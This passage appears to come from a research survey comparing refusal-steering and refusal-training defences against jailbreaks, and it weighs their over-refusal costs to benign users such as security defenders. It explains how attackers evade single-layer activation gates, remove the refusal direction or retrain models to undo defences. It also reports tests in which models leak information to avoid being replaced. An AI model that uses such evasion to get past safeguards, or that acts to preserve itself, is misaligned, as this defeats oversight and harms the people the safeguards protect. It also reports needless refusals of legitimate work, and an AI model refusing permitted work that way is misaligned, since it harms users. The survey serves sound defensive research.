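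Raising the strength of each method stopped more attacks and increased over-refusal. On multi-turn attacks, the weight adapter gave a better tradeoff than refusal steering at every strength tested. The activation adapter stopped more multi-turn attacks than refusal steering only at strengths of 1 or more, where over-refusal was higher.

The adapters have a sensible default strength because they are trained at α = 1, whereas the refusal direction needs a calibration sweep. An operator could also raise the strength for a user whom a monitor has repeatedly flagged, without ending the conversation. The sweep didn't include coding or tool use, though, so it isn't clear how much of the loss on those tasks a lower strength would avoid.

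### Effects on misaligned behaviour

Lowet and Kurzeja also tested whether the defences reduce harmful behaviour that the user hasn't requested. In one test, Claude Sonnet 5 played users and tools in conversations of up to 15 turns, and Claude Opus 5 scored six behaviours from 1 to 10. These included reinforcing a user's delusions, evading instructions and protecting itself from being shut down.

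Refusal steering and the weight adapter each lowered the average score across the six behaviours by 2.4 points, and the activation adapter lowered it by 3.5. The system prompts lowered it by less than a point. Refusal steering helped most with delusions, perhaps because a model that is more likely to refuse is less likely to go along with them. It didn't reduce self-preservation. Each behaviour had only ten scenarios, so the scores for individual behaviours are uncertain.

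In another test, Qwen acted as an email agent at a fictional company, where it could leak embarrassing information to reach its goal or avoid being replaced. It leaked information in 39% of runs without a defence and 41% with the safety system prompt. The constitution system prompt reduced this to 21%, refusal steering to 8%, and each of the two difference adapters to less than 3%.

Some of the adapters' improvement may come from damaged tool use. A leak counted only if it appeared in the model's tool calls, so a model that called tools incorrectly could seem safer. The activation adapters that were trained only on the control documents, which contained no ethics, cut leaking to 15% but also lowered the BFCL score by 33 points. Damaged tool use can't explain much of the result for refusal steering, because steering lowered the BFCL score by only one point.

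The patterns were generally similar on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-E4B and Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, but the effects were somewhat smaller and varied more between methods. Each of these tests used only one training run. On the email test, Llama with the activation adapter produced degenerate replies. Lowet and Kurzeja didn't test attackers who have the weights and optimise prompts against an adapter.

### The blind spot of a single-layer gate

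An attacker can defeat a gated defence by keeping the gate from switching on. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) argues that this weakness is built into any gate that compares activations at one layer with a benign reference. In a November 2026 note, Mitra states that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's experimental results unsupported, but that the argument doesn't depend on those results.

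A gate of this kind switches steering on only when activations fall outside a region treated as benign. If a harmful prompt produces activations inside that region, steering stays off, and checking again at each new token doesn't help while the activations remain there. AlphaSteer has a similar weakness because it barely pushes such activations.

This is true almost by definition, because a gate that uses only a score must treat two prompts with the same score alike. It doesn't show whether harmful prompts with benign scores exist, how common they are, or whether an attacker who can't see the activations could find them.

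There is also a limit to how benign a working attack's activations can look. If a harmful prompt and a benign one had identical activations at some layer for every token, all later layers would compute the same thing, so the model would give the same probabilities for the first word of its reply. A harmful prompt that gets a different answer must therefore usually differ from a benign one somewhere in those activations. A gate can miss the difference because it reduces thousands of numbers to a single score, often from just one token or an average. The jailbreak that got no push in the earlier three-number example of AlphaSteer escaped this way.

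A gate that read more layers would be harder to evade, but it could still miss harmful inputs. Any detector that passes some inputs will also pass a harmful input that scores like them, whether it reads one layer, every layer or the text itself. Mitra's argument is therefore a reason to measure what a gate misses, but it doesn't show that single-layer gates are useless.

In separate experiments, *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured activations along harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. At the end of the prompt, successful attacks that hid a request in code scored close to benign prompts on both directions. Once the models began writing harmful replies, their activations moved away from those for benign replies, though less than with other attacks. A gate that also checks activations during the reply might therefore catch some attacks it misses in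 the prompt.

### Training a model to refuse without its refusal direction

Developers can also use the refusal direction during training, so the defence becomes part of the weights. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, do this by repeatedly removing the direction. They reason that jailbreaks work by suppressing refusal, so a model that learns to refuse without the direction should also resist jailbreaks it hasn't seen.

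Their method, DeepRefusal, finds one refusal direction in advance using Arditi and colleagues' procedure. During training, it removes the direction at random layers and tokens:

x′ = x − q m (x · r̂) r̂

Here q is 1 with probability p for each layer, m is 1 with probability p for each token at that layer, and both are otherwise 0. With p = 0.5, training therefore removes the direction from about a quarter of the activations at a time. The model must still refuse harmful requests, including in examples where its reply has already begun to comply. The training data also includes ordinary conversations and 500 prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench to limit over-refusal.

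On Llama 3 8B, DeepRefusal cut the success rate of harmful requests hidden in code from 87.1% to 0.2%. It also cut the success rate of harmful requests made after removing the refusal direction from 92.5% to 0.2%. Ordinary refusal training on the same data left these rates at 58.8% and 83.5%, so practice at refusing alone doesn't explain the improvement.

The value of p sets the balance between robustness and over-refusal. These percentages come from a separate sweep on Llama 3 8B:

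| p | Attack success, hidden in code | Attack success, direction removed | Benign prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.7 | 77.7 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 79.7 | 22.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 73.5 | 23.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 28.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 49.5 |

At p = 0.3, DeepRefusal stops nearly every request hidden in code and adds only 3.5 points of over-refusal compared with p = 0. It needs p = 0.5 to resist attacks that remove the refusal direction. For those attacks, attackers must be able to change the model's activations, so an operator who keeps the weights private could use the lower setting.

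Other models resisted some attacks less well. Mistral 7B still answered 73.5% of the requests hidden in code, and removing a newly computed refusal direction from Llama 2 7B still succeeded 36.9% of the time. Llama 3's scores for general knowledge and mathematics fell only slightly, but its score on MT-Bench, which measures conversation quality, fell from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10.

Xie and colleagues don't report over-refusal for the original models, so their results can't support their conclusion that DeepRefusal doesn't significantly increase it. The models trained with DeepRefusal refused between 8.5% and 30.5% of 200 prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench. Ordinary refusal training produced higher rates on three of the four models.

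### Training harmfulness and refusal together

Chua and colleagues' method, HARC, instead trains the model so that the harmfulness and refusal directions are both active on harmful prompts. If an attack suppresses only one, the other should still lead to a refusal.

For a harmful prompt, training reduces:

loss = max(0, 0.5 − cos(x₁, h)) + max(0, 0.5 − cos(x₂, r))

Here x₁ is the activation at the end of the user's instruction, h is the harmfulness direction, x₂ is the activation at the end of the template and r is the refusal direction. The loss is zero once both cosine similarities reach 0.5. For benign prompts, a similar formula penalises any positive similarity. Training applies the same rules to the average activation over the first 32 tokens of the reply, using directions computed from replies. It also teaches the model to write refusals to harmful prompts and penalises changes to its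 predictions on benign ones.

The two terms in the formula are separate, so the loss doesn't directly make one direction activate the other. It raises activation along both directions on harmful prompts and relies on the model to learn a connection between them. After training, the two directions became much more similar in the targeted layers.

Chua and colleagues compared HARC with CAST, ordinary refusal training and Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to disrupt its own processing of harmful requests. They used four sets of jailbreaks. The harm score in the table averages a judge's ratings, rescaled so that 0 is a clear refusal and 100 is full compliance. It isn't the share of attacks that succeed. The last two columns show the percentage refused on XSTest and on CoCoNot, another test of over-refusal:

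| Model | Defence | Average harm score | Harm score, hidden in code | XSTest refused | CoCoNot refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 43.0 | 35.0 | 10.9 | 7.4 |
| | CAST | 35.5 | 34.3 | 28.3 | 26.2 |
| | Refusal training | 15.7 | 45.5 | 23.9 | 27.5 |
| | Circuit Breakers | 12.0 | 27.7 | 11.3 | 5.4 |
| | HARC | 9.2 | 29.0 | 3.5 | 8.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | None | 63.2 | 41.7 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
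| | CAST | 58.9 | 40.2 | 12.6 | 13.4 |
| | Refusal training | 25.7 | 50.5 | 33.9 | 40.9 |
| | Circuit Breakers | 50.9 | 39.2 | 5.7 | 8.1 |
| | HARC | 13.3 | 34.0 | 2.6 | 4.2 |

HARC greatly reduced the harm score on both models and lowered over-refusal on XSTest. Average scores on five ability tests hardly changed. CAST did much worse, but Chua and colleagues may have tested a poorly tuned version, since they describe only its refusal vector and strength, not how they set its gate.

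Training on the directions accounts for much of HARC's improvement. Without the direction terms, the average harm score over three of the jailbreak sets was 23.3 on Llama and 40.0 on Qwen. Adding them reduced the scores to 12.0 and 17.3, and also reduced over-refusal on XSTest.

Requests hidden in code remained difficult for HARC. Before training, they barely activated either direction at the end of the prompt, so HARC had little signal to strengthen. The larger models also over-refused more. In Qwen 2.5 72B, HARC cut the average harm score from 52.3 to 14.8, but refusals on CoCoNot rose from 2.7% to 14.8%.

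HARC and DeepRefusal have not been compared directly, but both papers tested Circuit Breakers on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. DeepRefusal stopped far more requests hidden in code than Circuit Breakers, but refused 29% of benign prompts, compared with 16.5% for Circuit Breakers. HARC did about as well as Circuit Breakers on requests hidden in code and refused about a third as many XSTest questions. This suggests that DeepRefusal is more robust and HARC causes less over-refusal, although the teams used slightly different models and trained Circuit Breakers separately.

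Both papers mostly used fixed prompts. Even the model-written jailbreaks that Chua and colleagues used came from existing collections, so their results don't show how HARC would perform against someone who revises prompts in response to its refusals. Neither team tested its training method against an attacker who designs prompts specifically to defeat it.

### When other people can retrain the model

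DeepRefusal protects against people who remove the refusal direction, but Xie and colleagues didn't test it against people who retrain the model. Chua and colleagues tested HARC against retraining. Training on about 160 harmful examples returned Llama to its original behaviour, about as quickly as with ordinary refusal training. Circuit Breakers remained partly effective until about 400 examples.

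Chua and colleagues attribute this to HARC altering only a narrow part of the model's activations, which helps preserve general ability but also gives an attacker less to undo. RepBend, the only defence in their test that withstood retraining, changes activations across many layers. On Llama, it also refused 88% of XSTest's safe questions before any attack.

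## Which legitimate requests are lost, and how many

Added refusal affects benign requests that sound harmful first, so a low average over-refusal rate can hide large losses for some groups of users.

### Refusal triggers

Models learn to refuse from training examples that pair a harmful request with a refusal. Much of the wording in these requests is harmless, but *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that models learn to associate it with refusal too, and calls such wording a refusal trigger. In one of the paper's examples, a model trained to refuse a request for steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents may also refuse to explain how to open a filing cabinet and retrieve documents legally.

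In one experiment, GPT-4o removed the harmful intent from training requests to produce harmless "triggers", then rewrote these in three versions that were less and less like the original. An "uncensored" Llama 3, which rarely refused anything, was then trained on a mixture of refusals and helpful answers. Training raised its refusal rate on the triggers from 3.6% to 71.4%. The rate after training fell as the wording moved away from the harmful examples, to 70.6%, 64.3% and 45.4% for the three rewrites.

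The researchers also used cosine similarity to compare a Llama 2 model's last-token activations for everyday requests with those for refusal triggers. The model had been trained only on refusals. The requests it refused lay closer to their nearest triggers than those it answered did.

This probably also helps explain over-refusal from steering, because benign requests worded like harmful ones will tend to score higher on the refusal direction. This is an inference, since Xue and colleagues didn't measure those scores.

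Training the model to answer the triggers reduced over-refusal. Llama 3 refused 21% of everyday requests when trained with 248 such examples, compared with 57% when the helpful examples were about 22,000 ordinary Alpaca instructions. But harmful requests also succeeded more often, rising from 1.4% to 8.0% on one test. The model trained with the Alpaca instructions also refused 96% of school mathematics problems, which hardly resemble harmful requests, so similar wording can't be the only cause of over-refusal.

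*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) found that in Llama 2 7B, harmful prompts and benign prompts likely to be refused looked distinct at layer 13 but increasingly overlapped in deeper layers. A gate might therefore separate them better at a middle layer than at a deeper one. This evidence comes from two-dimensional plots, which can miss differences along other directions.

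### Requests from people defending computer systems

Cybersecurity defenders need to discuss attacks in much the same words as attackers. In March 2026, Scale Labs, the research group of the AI data company Scale AI, published *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies 2,390 real interactions from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, refused 12.2% of requests overall. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening, which means making a system more secure, but none about analysing logs.

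Requests that contained attack-related words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, 2.72 times the 11.2% rate for other requests. But only about 120 requests contained such words, judging from the published rates, and they account for about 37 of the 291 refusals. A classifier that used a numerical summary of each request's meaning predicted refusals much better than one that used only attack-related words and claims of authorisation.

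The models refused 21.8% of requests that said the work was authorised or mentioned the competition, compared with 11.6% of other requests. Removing these mentions lowered the rate to 13.7%. Attackers also claim to be authorised, and a model can't check the claim. Adding a refusal direction doesn't solve this problem, because it gives the model no new information about the user.

The true refusal rates are probably lower. Campbell and colleagues detected refusals by phrase matching. In a sample of 200 replies, this method labelled 50% as refusals, while human annotators labelled 35%. The overall rate of 12.2% also includes deflections and vague answers, although Scale's own summary, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), describes them all as outright refusals.

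Newer models may refuse less of this work outright. In *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), eight models each received 50 ambiguous cybersecurity requests. Of the 400 results, 301 were compliant answers, 9 were refusals, and 14 were blocks by the provider.

### What added refusal would do to these requests

The Scale study measured ordinary safety-trained models, not steered ones. The threshold model from earlier in the report gives a rough idea of what steering might add. Suppose that the scores for each type of request follow a bell curve of the same width, and that steering raises every score by half a standard deviation:

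| Type of request | Refused without steering | Refused with steering |
|---|---|---|
| System hardening | 43.8% | 63% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% | 54% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% | 40% |
| Incident response | 18.9% | 35% |
| Everyday requests (assumed rate) | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Adding the same amount of the refusal direction raises over-refusal by 0.4 percentage points for everyday requests and by about 20 points for system-hardening requests. If 1% of an operator's benign traffic were system-hardening requests and the rest were everyday requests, average over-refusal would rise by only about 0.6 points, even though the model would refuse most system-hardening requests.

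### How many benign requests for each harmful one

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 0.1% are harmful. If steering adds 2 percentage points of over-refusal, the model turns away about 20,000 more benign requests. It can stop at most 1,000 more harmful ones, and fewer if the model already refused some of them. The service therefore loses at least about 20 benign requests for each additional harmful one it stops.

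Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm each harmful answer would cause. The benefits exceed the costs when:

p × D × H > (1 − p) × F × C

Here p is the share of requests that are harmful, D is the increase in the share of harmful requests stopped, and F is the increase in over-refusal. H is the average harm prevented by stopping one harmful request, and C is the average cost of refusing a benign one. The next table shows how many times larger than C the harm H must be for the defence to break even, with F fixed at 2 percentage points:

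| Share of requests that are harmful | Harmful requests per million | Extra benign requests refused | Break-even H/C if D = 100% | Break-even H/C if D = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 19,998 | 200 | 400 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 19,980 | 20 | 40 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 19,800 | 2 | 4 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 18,000 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

If a false refusal wastes five minutes of a user's time, 40 of them waste more than three hours. Refusing to write an insult is unlikely to be worth that much time, but refusing to help with a biological weapon could be worth far more, even if very few of the people who ask could build one. H should count only harm that the refusal prevents, so it is small if the user can easily get the same answer elsewhere.

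The harm from a false refusal also varies. Someone who wants a recipe can rephrase the request, but an automated security agent may fail to respond to an attack. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated one part of this harm from chat logs in which the same model refused some requests and answered others that were nearly identical. In 7 of the 13 cases with precise enough data, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message, while the other six showed no clear effect. At the rates in those seven cases, 20,000 refusals would end roughly 600 to 3,500 conversations early. Kireyev studied older models and risky prompts, so people with plainly benign requests may react differently.

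Some limits on over-refusal look much too loose for a general service. *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which presents a method for making models refuse selected categories, treats refusing up to 10% of benign requests as feasible for deployment. If that rate applied to all traffic and 0.1% of requests were harmful, the model would refuse about 100 benign requests for each harmful one, even if it refused every harmful request.

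When attacks are rare, a defence can interrupt more benign interactions than the number of attacks it stops. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) considers a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly intervenes in 0.1% of benign interactions. If 0.1% of all interactions are attacks, then in every 100,000 interactions it stops 90 attacks and interrupts about 100 benign interactions. The paper recommends repeating this calculation for a range of attack rates, because operators rarely know the real one.

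Operators can also raise the share of harmful requests among those they steer by steering only sessions that a monitor flags. If the monitor flagged half of the harmful requests and 1% of the benign ones, this share would rise from 0.1% to almost 5%.

### Why tests and real traffic give different rates

Calculating how many legitimate requests are lost requires an over-refusal rate for the operator's own traffic, which neither XSTest nor OR-Bench provides. The two tests also give different rates for the same models. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran both on six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026. The models refused 0.4–2.8% of the safe XSTest prompts but 6.2–32.8% of the prompts in the hard subset of OR-Bench.

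Much of this gap is expected, because the hard subset of OR-Bench contains only prompts that leading models had already refused. XSTest has been public since 2023, so developers have had plenty of time to fix the mistakes it reveals. *ORFuzz* (2025) argues that static tests like these often fail to trigger over-refusal in newer models.

XSTest scores may also be a poor guide to other over-refusal. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found a weak negative correlation (−0.16) between models' XSTest scores and their scores on newly generated benign questions. False refusals on the new questions were most common for hate and discrimination (16.3%) and sensitive history or politics (13.3%), and much rarer for illegal activities (3.3%). A service's false refusal rate will therefore depend on what its users ask about.

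False positive rates can be much higher on difficult test prompts than on ordinary requests. *PGuard* (2026), which describes a monitor from Alibaba that reads activations, reports average rates of 6–15% on XSTest and OR-Bench, compared with 3.7–5.1% on requests from Alpaca and WildChat. If an operator blocked everything the monitor flagged, even the lower rates would mean at least 37,000 refusals per million benign requests.

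Tests that use only easy prompts can miss false refusals. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), two defences, Self-Reminder and RPO, refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and coding questions. On the harder prompts in XSTest, they raised refusals by about 8 and 16 percentage points. An operator needs a sample of real traffic to estimate how many false refusals occur, and harder prompts to find out which users these refusals affect.

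Studies may also differ in whether they count prompts blocked by a separate filter as refusals. On the hard subset of OR-Bench, Claude Opus 5 refused 6.2% of the prompts itself, and Anthropic's separate filter blocked another 17.4%. Jordan counted these separately. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test with biology prompts, counts both as refusals. The over-refusal rate for Opus 5 could therefore be 6.2% or 23.6%, depending on the counting method. Steering would change only the model's own refusals.

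### What a refusal count misses

Phrase matching can overcount or undercount refusals. Across all of Jordan's prompts, it gave GPT-5 mini a refusal rate of 32.8%, compared with 20.9% from two language-model judges. GPT-5 mini often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered. Opus 5 refused more conversationally, and its refusal rate was 7.0% by phrase matching and 11.5% by the judges.

Even a good judge is less reliable on unclear replies. Joad and colleagues had three people label replies to XSTest. WildGuard matched their labels on 96.3% of the replies the annotators agreed on, but matched the majority label on only 89.5% of all replies. Errors of this size could easily hide a 2-point rise in over-refusal, particularly if steering makes more replies ambiguous.

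Partial answers are especially easy to miss. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) defines partial compliance as a reply that gives general information the user can't act on and contains no refusal wording. If someone asks how to remove malware and gets only a paragraph on why malware is dangerous, they haven't received the help they needed, but many judges would count the reply as an answer.

Needless warnings don't count as refusals either. *CapTrack* (2026) records how often replies contain disclaimers or expressions of uncertainty and how often the first sentence answers the question. Comparing these rates with and without steering would show whether a defence makes the model more evasive on benign requests.

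When researchers clamped a refusal feature in Phi-3, the model also became less accurate on benchmark questions, even though it refused none of them. Over-refusal tests therefore have to check whether the model's answers are correct, as well as whether it answers at all.

Single-prompt tests also don't measure what happens later in a conversation. In *Same Request, Different Boundary*, models complied with ambiguous requests 17.5 percentage points less often when the conversation already contained a refusal. Compliance with benign requests fell too, so one false refusal might lead to others.

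### Testing for side effects

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) proposes three tests of whether steering changes only what it is meant to change. The general test checks fluency and unrelated abilities, such as mathematics. The control test checks whether closely related behaviour that should not change stays the same. The robustness test checks whether that behaviour also stays the same on unfamiliar or adversarial prompts.

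They applied these tests to steering that makes models refuse less, using five methods on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. Most methods reduced over-refusal and had little effect on general ability or on safety with plain harmful requests. But when the researchers added a jailbreak before those requests, the share of safe replies fell by 5 to 30 percentage points in all 20 combinations of model and method. In Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 55% to between 25% and 36%, depending on the method. The first two tests alone would have missed most of this loss of safety.

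Goyal and Daumé found that harmful requests with a jailbreak produced activations close to those of harmless requests, so steering the model to answer one group also affected the other. The same overlap should make it hard to add refusal that stops well-disguised attacks without increasing over-refusal.

A model with an added refusal defence should still answer benign requests. The control test could use benign prompts like those used to set up the defence, and the robustness test could use unfamiliar ones, such as requests about security work, prompts in other languages and harmless requests inside jailbreak templates. The robustness test would have revealed CAST's failure on mathematics problems.

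The general test also needs suitable prompts. Goyal and Daumé measured fluency only on replies to neutral instructions, because a stock refusal is fluent. A fluency score alone would not show that a defence had made the model refuse everything.
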